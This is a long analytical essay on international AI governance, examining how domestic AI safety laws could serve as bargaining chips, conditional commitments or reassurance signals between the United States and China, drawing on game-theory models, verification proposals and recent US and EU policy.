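Schelling imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes a binding $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, so a seller who knows about the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Congress can constrain a president in the same way. If it has fixed his position by law and won't meet again in time to change it, foreign governments can see that he can't concede.

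Suppose two governments negotiate over how strict their shared AI rules will be, on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 100 (a complete halt). State A wants strict rules and will accept 30 or more, while State B wants looser ones and will accept 70 or less. If they settle on the midpoint of the range both accept, they agree on 50. If A's legislature refuses anything below 55, the possible deals run from 55 to 70, and the midpoint rises to 62.5. If the legislature refuses anything below 75, there is no deal, because B won't go above 70.

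Putnam applied Schelling's point to win-sets. His example is the Panama Canal talks, in which the secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

The tactic is a gamble if A doesn't know exactly how far B will go. A's minimum is 30, so it considers no deal about as bad as a deal at 30. Suppose A values every point on the scale equally, and its legislature's demand for 55 leads either to a deal at 62.5 or to no deal. A then does better on average with the demand than with a certain deal at 50 only if the chance of a deal is above about 62 percent.

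A legislature's constraints can also move a deal away from what its negotiator wants. If A's legislature feared losing the race and refused anything stricter than 40, the even split would be 35, which A's negotiator likes less than 50. Members of Congress who would reject a treaty for being too weak help a president who wants strict limits, but those who would reject it for slowing American companies do not.

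Schelling was also aware that both sides may tie their hands at once, and that each may bargain with whoever the other's commitment depends on. If B's leaders publicly refused anything above 50 while A's legislature insisted on 55, there would be no deal, even though both governments would have accepted 50. The seller of the house could pay the third party to cancel the bet, and a foreign government could offer concessions that particular senators want.

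### What formal models found

Since the 1990s, political scientists have tested Schelling's claim with formal models, and many have found exceptions. One concerns what negotiators know about their own legislatures. In *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?* (1993), Iida finds that when only the foreign government lacks information, domestic constraints may or may not help, but they don't make ratification difficult. When domestic politics itself is uncertain, ratification can fail, although the constrained negotiator may still do better on average. In the example above, if A's legislature were equally likely to insist on 55 or on 65, a deal at 62.5 would fail half the time.

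*Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations* (Milner and Rosendorff, 1997) finds that without elections, a hawkish legislature helps the negotiator only if it isn't too hawkish. With an election coming, the executive can't be sure what the next legislature will accept. Greater division between the executive and the legislature then makes ratification more likely to fail and weakens the executive's influence over the foreign country. Washington will have a divided government from January, so this is a reason not to rely on Schelling's tactic.

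Elections can distort bargaining even when no legislature has to approve the deal. A hawkish leader can credibly threaten to walk away and therefore renegotiate on better terms after an election. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) shows that if voters choose candidates based on what those candidates will do next, this advantage can lead hawks to reject deals that would benefit both countries. In extreme cases, hawks accept worse deals than doves would.

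The negotiator and the people who approve the deal may also want different things. *The Logic of Two-Level Games with Endogenous Domestic Coalitions* (Mo, 1994) models a negotiator with her own interest in the outcome and domestic groups, some of which have no veto. Constraints can then make her better or worse off, depending on how much power she has relative to those groups. In *Domestic Institutions and International Bargaining* (Mo, 1995), the negotiator can choose to give someone at home a veto. She will often do so, partly because granting it gives the foreign government credible information about her own preferences. She won't if that government is unsure of her preferences and the veto holder's preferences are too far from hers.

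These models mostly constrain one side. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar 2001) constrains both. If one negotiator faces a high constraint and the other a low or medium one, the first gets a better deal than if neither were constrained. With incomplete information, the opposite can happen, and delay can leave both countries worse off. Washington and Beijing seem close to the incomplete-information case. American constraints are fairly visible, since senators vote and give speeches, but Americans know little about what China's ministries or its military would refuse.

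Other work supports Schelling. Yoo and Sethi (2024), in *Group Bargaining*, find that requiring a larger majority for ratification raises a country's expected gain. Humphreys, in *Strategic Ratification*, argues that earlier models understate the influence of ratifiers (the people who must approve a deal) because they assume that a rejected deal ends the talks. In his model, two negotiators take turns making proposals and continue after a rejection. A patient ratifier can turn down an acceptable foreign proposal because she expects a better one from her own side. The foreign negotiator knows this and offers more. The result holds widely, with exceptions when negotiators are very impatient and the issue is hard to divide. In one exception, the negotiators' payoffs fall from 9 and 10 without a ratifier to 8.3 and 9.7 with one.

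Humphreys also finds that a negotiator benefits most from a ratifier who is extreme on the issues the two countries dispute but agrees with the negotiator on the issues where both countries want the same thing. A Senate that demanded tough inspections of Chinese data centers would help an American president, provided it also supported shared measures against AI-designed pathogens. If senators were split over those measures, China could win some of them over with a concession that did nothing for the president.

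However, Humphreys assumes that everyone, including the ratifier, prefers any agreement to none. A senator who would rather race than sign has no reason to wait for a better treaty. There is some evidence from real talks, but it comes from trade. *Domestic and International Asymmetries in US-EU Trade Negotiations* attributes the European Union's frequent successes against the United States to the bargaining power EU institutions give their negotiators, using the farm talks of 1986 to 1993 as its case.

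The models suggest that a moderate, well-understood constraint often helps. But several of them are mainly about who gets more of a fixed benefit. In AI, failing to agree could be much worse than agreeing on slightly disappointing terms, so a government that risks a breakdown to get better terms could lose most of the deal's benefit.

### Refusing a deal and keeping one

Schelling's claim is about what a government can refuse, but a trade also depends on what it can promise. Putnam notes that the separation of powers gives American negotiators more bargaining power but makes other governments warier of dealing with them.

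In one round of trade talks, American negotiators agreed to abolish a method of valuing imports called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. A 1974 law then tried to reassure trading partners by guaranteeing that Congress would vote on future trade deals without amendments. Congress could do the same for AI by promising such a vote on any package that combined an American safety mandate with a Chinese one. The promise wouldn't guarantee that the package passed, but it would stop Congress from changing terms that Beijing had already accepted.

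### Why a safety mandate is an awkward chip

Governments usually bargain with things they would be happy to keep if the talks failed, such as tariffs. A safety mandate is different because it is meant to protect the government's own public. If the government enacts it unconditionally, the rival benefits from that restraint without giving anything in return, but holding it back as a bargaining chip leaves the public unprotected while the talks continue.

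Both options can turn out badly in the worked example. When q = 0.25, a state that is strict alone wins a quarter of the time. If one state is strict unconditionally, its rival expects a payoff of 57 from being lax and 54 from being strict, so it stays lax. The strict state then expects 33. The chance of disaster falls only from 30 percent to 25, because the lax rival usually wins. If the government instead holds its mandate back, both states are lax and the chance of disaster stays at 30 percent until they reach a deal.

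A conditional mandate, which binds only while the rival applies a comparable rule, changes the rival's options. The rival's expected value is 54 if it is strict, since both states are then strict, but 42 if it is lax, since the mandate then lapses and both are lax. The rival should therefore be strict, and the chance of disaster falls to 10 percent.

But the rival has to believe that the mandate will lapse. At q = 0.25 it should, because a government facing a lax rival gets 42 by dropping its mandate and 33 by keeping it. At q = 0.40, where a mandate is a smaller handicap, the government would get 44.4 by keeping it and 42 by dropping it, so a threat to drop it would not be credible. The threat would also be unnecessary, because the rival already does better by being strict (54) than by being lax (49.2).

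The testing and short reviews now under discussion probably put q between 0.4 and 0.5, so if these estimates are about right, Washington has little to gain by making them conditional on a rival's restraint. Such conditions make more sense for a long halt in development or a tight limit on computing power, where acting alone could put a country at a serious disadvantage. A government could keep the tests whatever its rival does and make only the stricter limits conditional.

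Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gets a similar result from a more detailed simulation of a leading country and a follower six months behind. In the simulation, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 percent if both race. A 12-month pause reduces it to 29 percent if only the leader pauses and 27 percent if both do, so the follower's cooperation adds very little at that length. A leader that pauses alone for more than 12 months gets overtaken, so longer pauses need an agreement. A mutual pause of 24 months reduces the risk to 7 percent.

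These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the danger ends as soon as one country completes its most advanced system, perhaps because it can then protect everyone. If each country's program instead stays dangerous until it is complete, the 24-month mutual pause leaves a risk of 79 percent rather than 7 percent. Gan also finds that some domestic rules make the leader's own program safer but raise the global risk, because they let the follower catch up late in the race, when both countries' systems are most powerful.

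### Making the threat to repeal believable

Public support helps a government pass a safety mandate, but it can also make the mandate useless as a bargaining chip. In the worked example at q = 0.25, a government facing a lax rival gains 9 by dropping its mandate. If voters would punish the government by more than that, it will keep the mandate anyway, and a rival that follows American polls will know this. Lobbying against the mandate makes repeal more likely, so developers who complain loudly about a conditional law might make the threat of repeal more convincing abroad.

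The wording of the law also affects whether a rival believes the threat. Under an ordinary law, the threat is that Congress will pass a repeal, which usually takes 60 votes in the Senate. A rival could reasonably doubt that this would happen. A law could instead expire automatically unless the president certified every six months that the rival had comparable rules. The threat would then take effect without a vote, much like the bet in Schelling's example.

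Automatic expiry gives the president a lot of power, though. A president who disliked the mandate could let it expire by refusing to certify a rival that was complying. Another might certify a rival that was cheating, to keep good relations with Beijing. Congress could leave the finding to an independent body, but that body would have to rely on intelligence that the president controls.

Being able to make believable promises also carries a risk. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could commit to not abusing very powerful AI, warns that this ability might help adversaries coerce the country. A government that can't bind itself has an excuse for refusing their demands. The paper nonetheless suggests that an agreement between several countries may allow stronger forms of restraint than one country could adopt alone.

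### How quickly a government must catch cheating

A conditional mandate only works if each government can tell whether the other is complying. Gan models the cost of finding out. Two countries agree to pause, pay for monitoring and then decide whether to advance in secret. If one catches the other in time, it restarts its own program and the race resumes, just as it would if a conditional mandate lapsed. Cooperation is possible only if some level of monitoring satisfies

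ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w ≤ m ≤ (C − R)/η

Here C is a country's payoff from a mutual pause, T its payoff from cheating without being caught in time, and R its payoff from an open race. The response window, w, is the number of months within which the other country must detect the cheating. The intensity of monitoring, m, is the expected number of findings per month when someone cheats, and η is the price of monitoring. The left side is the least monitoring that makes cheating unattractive, and the right side is the most that a country would pay for. Both conditions must hold for both countries.

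In Gan's main example, a country gets 2.5 from complying (C), 3.2 from cheating undetected (T) and 1 if it is caught cheating (R). With a 12-month window for catching a cheater, deterrence requires about 0.032 findings per month, and the countries would accept enough monitoring to produce up to 0.056. At the lower rate, a cheater has only a 32 percent chance of being caught in time, but that is enough because being caught lowers its payoff from 3.2 to 1. A country that wants to prevent cheating, and not just make it unprofitable on average, would need much more monitoring.

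Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so the time a cheating follower needs to reach the leader's frozen level shrinks from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. Once it falls below about 6.9 months, which happens in month 19 in the example, deterrence costs more than the countries would pay. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan designed the model partly to test Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project under which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040. Judging by his results, a pause that long would need cheaper monitoring, extra safety commitments or slower growth in computing power.

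His example lets the leader restart immediately, but domestic politics could easily prevent this. Each month a government needs to lift its own mandate leaves it one month less to respond. On his numbers, a leader that needed more than about five months could not deter cheating on acceptable terms even on the first day, and Congress often takes longer than that to change a law. This is another reason to make the mandate expire automatically or to let the president suspend it in an emergency.

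Gan assumes the payoffs rather than estimating them, so the month in which cooperation ends is only an illustration. He also treats being overtaken as decisive, although in his simulation a follower that cheated from the start of a 36-month pause would overtake the paused leader, who would then restart on schedule and still finish first. Cheating is therefore a serious threat only if a temporary lead is valuable, for example because a country could use it to attack.

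### Can each side see what the other is doing?

Cheating on an AI agreement might be worth a great deal of money. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore plans for governments that spend billions of dollars on secret projects and billions more on evading inspection. It covers only how to detect cheating, not what should happen to a cheater. One possible response is a conditional mandate, under which the other country's rules would lapse.

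*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft agreement under which the United States and China would each run their own verification effort, so neither would have to trust an international body to catch the other's violations. Its promise not to interfere with the other side's satellites and other remote surveillance is borrowed from a treaty on missile defenses. The draft also provides protection and asylum for whistleblowers. The whistleblower clauses could be hard to ratify in Beijing because China would have to accept that the United States might shelter Chinese engineers who reported on their own government.

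Verification might also change domestic politics. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the lack of rules and of ways to check compliance is already leading governments to lower their safety standards. If American legislators could see that Chinese developers faced the same tests, some of them might support a mandate. This would enlarge the win-set even if nobody's opinion of AI changed. Verification would do less to persuade companies that oppose a mandate because of its cost.

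A government can leave an agreement openly as well as cheat on it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concludes that agreements based on verification would probably be fairly stable even though states could suddenly leave, because a state that left would find it hard to build a large lead before the others reacted. The agreements would be even more stable if they greatly reduced the risk of catastrophe, since each state would then lose more by leaving.

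### What counts as a comparable rule

Governments would also have to agree on when their rules match. Many proposals apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, because governments can measure it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Better algorithms reduce the computing that a given capability needs, so models below a fixed threshold can become more capable over time. One proposal would have governments revise the threshold at least once a year, and two researchers suggest revising it as often as every couple of months. Congress could not keep up if it had to approve each revision.

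Matching tests would be harder than matching thresholds. Small changes in how testers phrase a question can change a model's score, and Britain's AI Security Institute has said current tests can't certify a system as safe. Governments may also keep foreign testers away from the most sensitive information about their models. Scholefield and colleagues therefore expect that national institutes would have to accept each other's results, which requires trust that Washington and Beijing don't have.

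Even identical rules can have unequal effects. A limit on the computing power used in each training run would hold back American developers more than Chinese ones, which have fewer chips. Beijing might like such a deal for that reason, and Washington might consider it unfair. China could also point to its strict controls on what chatbots say and claim that its rules are already tougher. A law that required only "comparable" rules would invite this argument, so the law would need to list the tests, security measures and limits that count as comparable.

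### Proposals for conditional treaties

In the Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, the condition is the level of danger, not a rival's behavior. Developers above a computing threshold would face audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Such a treaty would still protect the public if one member cheated, whereas a mandate conditional on a rival's behavior would not. But it gives a potential cheater less reason to comply, unless the treaty adds some other penalty.

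Robert Trager and others have proposed an international organization that would certify countries whose rules met its standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with the rest. This gives a government a better bargaining tool than a safety mandate, because it can withhold trade from a rival without removing any protection from its own citizens. But the strength of that tool depends on how much the rival wants to trade. Chinese developers sell little to the US government, and people can download many of their models for free. Access to American chips would be a much stronger incentive, but the chips would also help China catch up.

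Others doubt that a treaty is realistic soon. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who recommend voluntary standards and joint statements instead, because negotiating and ratifying a treaty is slow and the United States, China and the EU regulate AI so differently. Voluntary standards don't need a US Senate vote, but a government can quietly drop them, so they give a rival little reason to change its own rules.

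### American pressure on Europe's rules

No government has yet traded a safety mandate for a rival's restraint. In the closest case, the pressure runs in the opposite direction. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and since early 2025 the United States has pressed it to loosen the digital rules it already has.

In 2025, the US government pressed the EU to change its digital rules. In February, Vice President JD Vance criticized European regulation of American technology companies at a summit in Paris. The same month, President Trump threatened tariffs, in a memorandum, against countries whose digital taxes, fines or regulations burdened American firms. In April, the US mission to the EU objected to a planned code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. In a joint statement on trade in August, both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU confirmed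 that it would not charge websites for network use. The statement didn't mention the AI Act. In November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European ministers that they could get relief from steel and aluminum tariffs if they changed their digital rules.

The EU weakened the AI Act. On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of changes, the Digital Omnibus, and the part on AI came into force on July 27, 2026. It delayed the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to August 2, 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The package also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

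The Commission would have faced pressure within Europe to delay the rules even without American demands, although the timing also fits the theory that Europe gave in to the United States. In 2024, Mario Draghi had complained in his report on European competitiveness about the burden of EU technology rules, including the AI Act. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. The technical standards that would have told companies how to comply were also late.

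The content of the package is better evidence than its timing. Washington complained most clearly about the AI Act's code for general-purpose models, which matters most to American developers. The Commission's proposal kept the duties for those models but delayed the rules for high-risk uses, which European manufacturers, banks and employers had complained about. The Commission also kept enforcing other digital rules that Washington disliked, and fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million in December 2025. The EU seems to have loosened its rules most where its own companies wanted it to, while resisting demands that were mainly American.

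American pressure may still have had an effect, by persuading undecided governments or making the Commission act sooner. As at Bonn, foreign demands may have helped a domestic faction that already wanted the change. Records of the Commission's internal discussions, or evidence that it dropped a measure only Washington opposed, would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

Whatever the cause, Europe doesn't seem to have got much in return for the delay. Five days after the Commission proposed it, Lutnick was still demanding changes to the EU's digital rules. Since European companies already wanted the delay, Washington had little reason to offer anything for it. An American government would have the same problem if it asked Beijing for concessions in exchange for a safety mandate that Congress was about to pass anyway.

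## Can a domestic safety law convince a rival government?

The United States can't win concessions from China by offering a safety mandate that Congress would pass anyway, but Chinese leaders might still learn from it. If they came to believe that Washington would really restrain its developers, they might be more willing to restrain their own. Political scientists call this kind of signaling reassurance. They disagree about how often it works, and a law meant mainly to protect a country's own citizens is an unusual way to attempt it.

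### Paying now or paying later

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders sink costs when they spend resources in advance, for example by mobilizing troops. They tie their hands when they set up a penalty for breaking their word, for example by making a public promise that voters would punish them for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely.

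A believable signal has to separate two types of government. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains that most models of reassurance involve one type with the preferences of an assurance game and another with those of a prisoner's dilemma. The first type, a cautious government, would match a strict rival, while the second, a racing government, would exploit it. The signal separates them if the cautious government would gain more from being believed than it loses by sending the signal, and the racing government would lose more than it gains. If both would send the signal, the rival learns nothing from it about which type it faces.

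In the worked example with q at 0.35, each government gets 42 when both are lax and 54 when both are strict, so convincing the rival is worth 12 to a cautious government. Suppose a racing government has the same payoffs, except that lobbying by developers makes strictness worth 5 less to it. If it persuades its rival to be strict and then stays lax, it gets 51.8, a gain of 9.8. A sunk cost therefore distinguishes the cautious government from the racing one only if it is between 9.8 and 12, which means the cautious government must give up at least four-fifths of its gain.

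Tying hands requires a much smaller sacrifice. Suppose a government would face a penalty for going lax after passing a strict law. The cautious government never incurs it. Against a strict rival, the racing government gets 49 by keeping the law and 51.8 by dropping it, so a penalty above 2.8 would make it keep the law. With a penalty above 6.4, it would keep the law even against a lax rival. The rival still can't tell which type of government it faces, but it no longer needs to, because both types would keep the law. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying this distinction between signaling and commitment, which scholars had often muddled.

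*Demonstrating Restraint* is pessimistic about using sunk costs to reassure a rival. An aggressive state gains more from seeming harmless than a restrained one does, because it can exploit its lead later, so it will accept any sunk cost that the restrained state would accept. The same problem would arise in the worked example if the racing government valued winning at more than about 121 instead of 100. Pretending would then be worth more than 12 to it, and no sunk cost could separate the two types.

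### When a rival's belief matters

Convincing a rival is useful only if the rival's choice depends on what it believes. At q = 0.35, a state gains 2.2 by being strict if its rival is strict, and loses 1.4 if its rival is lax. It should therefore be strict only if it thinks the probability that its rival will be strict is above 1.4/(1.4 + 2.2), or about 0.39. When q is below 0.308, the prisoner's dilemma range, a state should be lax whatever it believes about its rival, and when q is above 0.368 it should always be strict.

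The table converts q into lost time with the earlier formula, using a σ of six months.

| q | Time lost by a state that is strict alone | How likely the rival must be to be strict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 2.2 months | 19 percent |
| 0.35 | 2.3 months | 39 percent |
| 0.33 | 2.6 months | 72 percent |
| 0.31 | 3.0 months | 97 percent |

So beliefs matter only for rules that set a country back by two to three months, or by four to six months if σ is 12. The testing and disclosure laws now under discussion cause delays of days or weeks. On these numbers, a rival should adopt similar laws without any reassurance, and no reassurance would persuade it to join a very long halt. The payoffs are invented, so the exact range means little. But a middle range like this probably exists, and the most familiar safety laws probably cause too little delay to fall within it. A government might still look at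 such a law for hints about whether its rival would accept a stricter one later.

A safety law can change a rival's choice without being conclusive evidence. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Washington will be strict, and would change its own choice if it thought the chance was 39 percent. A law would be enough if a cautious American government were one and a half times as likely to pass it as a racing one. If Beijing's initial estimate were 10 percent, the cautious government would have to be almost six times as likely to pass it.

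Passing a law first can also be a reasonable gamble. At q = 0.35, a government that goes first gets 54 if its rival follows and 40.6 if it doesn't, compared with 42 if both stay lax. The law is worth passing if the rival is more than about 10 percent likely to follow. This threshold is lower than the 39 percent in the table because a law passed first can influence the rival, whereas a government that has to guess what its rival will do can't affect that choice.

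### Cheap laws and expensive laws

A government that wanted to win whatever the risks might still make developers publish their safety policies, since that would please voters and barely slow anyone down. It would be much less willing to halt training for several months, so a rival would learn more from a halt. But a halt could also make a cautious government lose the race.

The table also shows that as the handicap grows, a rival that would have to adopt the same rule needs more certainty before it follows. As q falls from 0.36 to 0.31, the required probability rises from 19 to 97 percent. A law that imposes a larger handicap therefore has to be far more convincing to have the same effect.

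It also matters who bears the cost of a safety rule. Developers usually pay, and a government that wants to control its technology companies anyway may not mind. Beijing's crackdown on China's technology companies from 2020 to 2022 was expensive for them, but it did not show that the country was willing to slow down in AI. To convince a rival, a rule has to make the government give up something it would want in a race, such as its lead.

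Yoder argues that reassurance is generally harder than threatening, partly because the available signals hurt honest senders too. A leader who threatens war and means it loses nothing by staking his reputation on the threat. But a state that reduces its army to show peaceful intentions becomes more vulnerable to every country, including those it wasn't trying to reassure. A strict AI mandate likewise weakens a country's position against all its competitors.

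Another obstacle is that a rising state has good reasons to behave well until it no longer needs to. Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s, whose cooperation with American-led institutions was consistent both with peaceful aims and with waiting until it was stronger. In AI, the problem applies to both China and the United States. China gives up little by promising not to race while it is short of chips, and an American government near a breakthrough would have strong reasons to look harmless until it succeeded.

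One remedy Yoder mentions is to oppose a rising state to a limited extent whatever it does, so that a hostile one gains less by pretending to be friendly. American chip controls work a bit like this. As long as Washington doesn't relax them in return for Chinese safety rules, Beijing has little reason to adopt fake rules to get chips, but it also has less reason to adopt real ones to reassure Washington.

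### Rules that outsiders can check

Inspection and disclosure can avoid the trade-off because they burden a government that obeys its own law much less than one that breaks it. Suppose inspectors may catch the racing government in the worked example breaking its law early enough for the rival to turn lax too. The racing government gets 49 if it keeps the law, 51.8 if it cheats successfully and 42 if inspectors catch it, so it does better by keeping the law if they have at least a 29 percent chance of catching it. A cautious government bears only the burden of hosting the inspectors, which could be far less than the 9.8 it would otherwise have had to give up.

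In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage points out that the information that would prove a system harmless may also reveal trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses. He suggests using neutral auditors who confirm a claim without passing on all the evidence, and exchanges in which each side discloses a little more as trust grows. Legal disclosure requirements would also help companies, since none would be put at a commercial disadvantage by being the only one to share information. He also proposes a worldwide system of rewards for people who report false claims, similar to the bounties that American regulators pay for reports of financial fraud.

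Brundage is encouraged by nuclear and chemical inspections, which protected a good deal of secret information. He also cites Volkswagen's emissions scandal as a warning that companies can deceive regulators even about cars, which are much simpler to test than AI.

According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, a foreign government would need to confirm that the AI systems it knows about have the limits their owners claim, and that there are no powerful systems it doesn't know about. A domestic testing law helps with the first but does little for the second. To rule out secret systems, foreigners might have to track large amounts of computing power inside the United States, which developers and the US government would both resist.

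### Which of the 2023 examples still stand

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a Georgetown University research center, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner apply the idea of costly signals to AI. They add two kinds of cost to Fearon's. A government incurs installment costs in the future whatever it does. It incurs reducible costs up front but can recover some of them later, depending on how it behaves.

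Their examples have aged unevenly:

- Tying hands: they list policy statements, votes in international bodies and public commitments to test models. American developers still make such commitments, but the accord that six companies signed in September 2026 sets no consequences for breaking it.
- Sunk costs: they list licensing, registration and investment in testing facilities. Washington's current order says that it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing, while China has kept its registration system. The American government's testing center is still running, although part of its work is to measure how far Chinese models lag, which a government would want to know in a race.
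- Installment costs: they list lasting verification of AI systems and tools that account for the chips in data centers. These are still mostly proposals.
- Reducible costs: they list investment in models whose workings people can interpret. This continues, but developers have their own reasons to understand their products, so it shows little about a government's intentions.

One case study credits Anthropic with restraint for holding back Claude until a competitor had released a similar model. Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, so companies' signals of restraint can also expire.

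Licensing is also a doubtful example of a sunk cost. A government can't recover the political capital it spends to pass a licensing law. But developers pay most of the cost year by year, and they stop paying if the government repeals the law. A foreign government therefore has to judge how long the law will last.

### The order that lasted fifteen months

President Biden's October 30, 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. That December, Daniels discussed the order in an op-ed, CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023), which stressed the importance of clear signals in AI policy. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

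The order's reversal was foreseeable from public information. Before the 2024 election, Brundage noted that Trump had indicated he would reverse the order if he won, and that it might face a legal challenge before then. An analyst in Beijing could have read the same statements and the polls, and put the order's chance of surviving at perhaps a half. If the order had been as demanding as the strict mandate in the example, that chance would have been enough for China to follow at q = 0.35 but not at q = 0.33. But the order mostly required reports, so it revealed little about how much speed Washington would give up.

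The order shows what *Demonstrating Restraint* calls the type shift problem. Models of signaling usually assume that a government's aims stay the same, but leaders can be voted out or change their minds. A signal that would be convincing if aims were fixed can fail if they might change. Biden may have been sincere, but Trump didn't share his aims. Trump then changed his own approach, from revoking safety rules to setting up voluntary testing 17 months later. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that regular diplomatic contact can help by keeping each side informed about the other's current aims.

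A statute would have been harder to undo. Trump couldn't have revoked a reporting law on his first day, though he could have appointed officials who enforced it weakly.

### What four real rules reveal

A foreign government trying to learn something from another country's safety rule would want to know whether it can see the rule working, whether anyone enforces it, how hard it is to repeal, and what other reasons the country might have had for adopting it.

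| Rule | Visible to foreigners | Enforcement | Who can end it | Other motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 | Public text, confidential reports | Reports were mandatory | The president alone | Protecting Americans from misuse |
| US order of June 2026 | Public text, but much of the testing is secret | Developers can decline | The president alone | Cyber defense and intelligence |
| California's SB 53 | Developers publish their safety policies | The state can seek fines | State legislators, Congress or a court | Protecting residents and pleasing voters |
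| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Public text, opaque approvals | Regulators can withhold approval | Party leaders | Control over political speech |

California's law does best on visibility and is hard to repeal, but it doesn't show what the federal government wants. Given Trump's campaign against state AI laws, Beijing could reasonably conclude that SB 53 will bind American developers for some time and that he wants to get rid of it. In Martin's terms, the law is a commitment but not much of a signal from Washington. Because it also imposes little cost, neither its durability nor Trump's opposition should change Chinese policy much.

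The federal system is harder for Beijing to interpret. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, complains that the White House has refused to publish its AI framework. It calls the result de facto licensing by the executive branch and worries that a president could abuse this power at home. The secrecy also weakens the system as a signal, because Beijing can't tell a strict review from a formality. Gottheimer's bill would be more durable, since only Congress could repeal it, but its reviews would take place inside an intelligence agency. Foreigners couldn't observe them and might doubt that their purpose was safety.

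Disclosure laws also leave out much of what a rival would most like to know. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* lists information about how well AI can automate AI research, how far companies have got with this and how they manage the risks. Developers don't have to disclose the vast majority of it. A developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one, so a rival that saw only the safety tests for released models would miss the part of the race it fears most.

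China's measures are strict and enforceable, but its rules on what chatbots may say could reflect either worries about dangerous AI or the Party's wish to control information. Only the first would suggest that China might slow down. Yoder argues that this kind of ambiguity is a particular problem for reassurance, because a state with hostile aims will misrepresent which issue motivates its behavior. His example is China's push for control of the South China Sea, which could be about natural resources, military power, shipping routes or national identity. Americans would care much more about some of these than others.

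### Are democratic promises easier to believe?

Cowhey (1993), in *Domestic institutions and the credibility of international commitment*, argues that domestic political constraints can bind leaders to international commitments even when nothing abroad forces them to comply. Domestic politics also affects how easily other countries can monitor a government. His cases are Japanese and American commitments to institutions such as NATO and the postwar trade regime. Lisa Martin makes a similar case for legislatures in *Democratic Commitments* (2000). According to a review by Alm and Burkhart, she finds that legislatures influence international cooperation far more than people usually think, in both presidential and parliamentary systems.

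The separate powers of Congress can weaken or strengthen an American commitment, depending mostly on whether it has become law. Before then, a president's promise is doubtful because the legislature can prevent him from delivering it, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. Once Congress has passed the law, its powers make the law hard to remove. A Chinese official should therefore give little weight to a president's pledge of mandatory testing, and considerably more to a statute that has survived an election.

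The legal form of a commitment also affects how reliable it is. *Creating Strong International Commitments* (Opinio Juris, 2008) argues that agreements approved by both chambers of Congress are more reliable than treaties approved by the Senate, partly because they are harder for one branch of government to undo alone. Critics reply that the two are equally strong. Either would be much stronger than an executive order.

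Cowhey and Martin's findings may not transfer well to AI. In trade, exporters lose money if their government breaks an agreement and foreigners retaliate, so they lobby to keep the agreement. No large American industry would lose money in the same way if China abandoned its AI safety rules. Allies also have other dealings that a broken promise would damage, whereas Washington and Beijing already expect the worst of each other.

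Voters might take the exporters' place, but it is unclear whether they would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a rival. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all. *Demonstrating Restraint*, however, cites a 2025 survey experiment which found that voters can make assurances credible. A domestic safety law has an advantage over a diplomatic promise, because voters who want protection from dangerous AI would object to its repeal even if they didn't care what China thought. The strong public support that makes a threat to repeal a mandate hard to believe, as the previous section explained, also makes a promise to keep it more believable.

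Governments may not want to bind themselves tightly enough to convince a rival. Reiter (2025) argues in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that states tend to avoid tying their hands. They would have good reason to avoid it with AI, because a government might need to relax its rules if its rival cheated or the technology changed.

### How each side reads the other

There is little public evidence of how Chinese officials interpret American safety laws, and the best available is secondhand. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that the Chinese "naturally view" American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap". He was talking about diplomatic proposals. A domestic law that binds American developers first should arouse less suspicion, because China loses nothing by ignoring it, but nobody has tested this.

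Chinese analysts may also see less difference between American companies and the American state than Americans do. After Google's DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, Chinese military researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power, according to research cited in *Demonstrating Restraint*. If that view is common, a law that restrained companies but not the armed forces might not reassure Chinese analysts.

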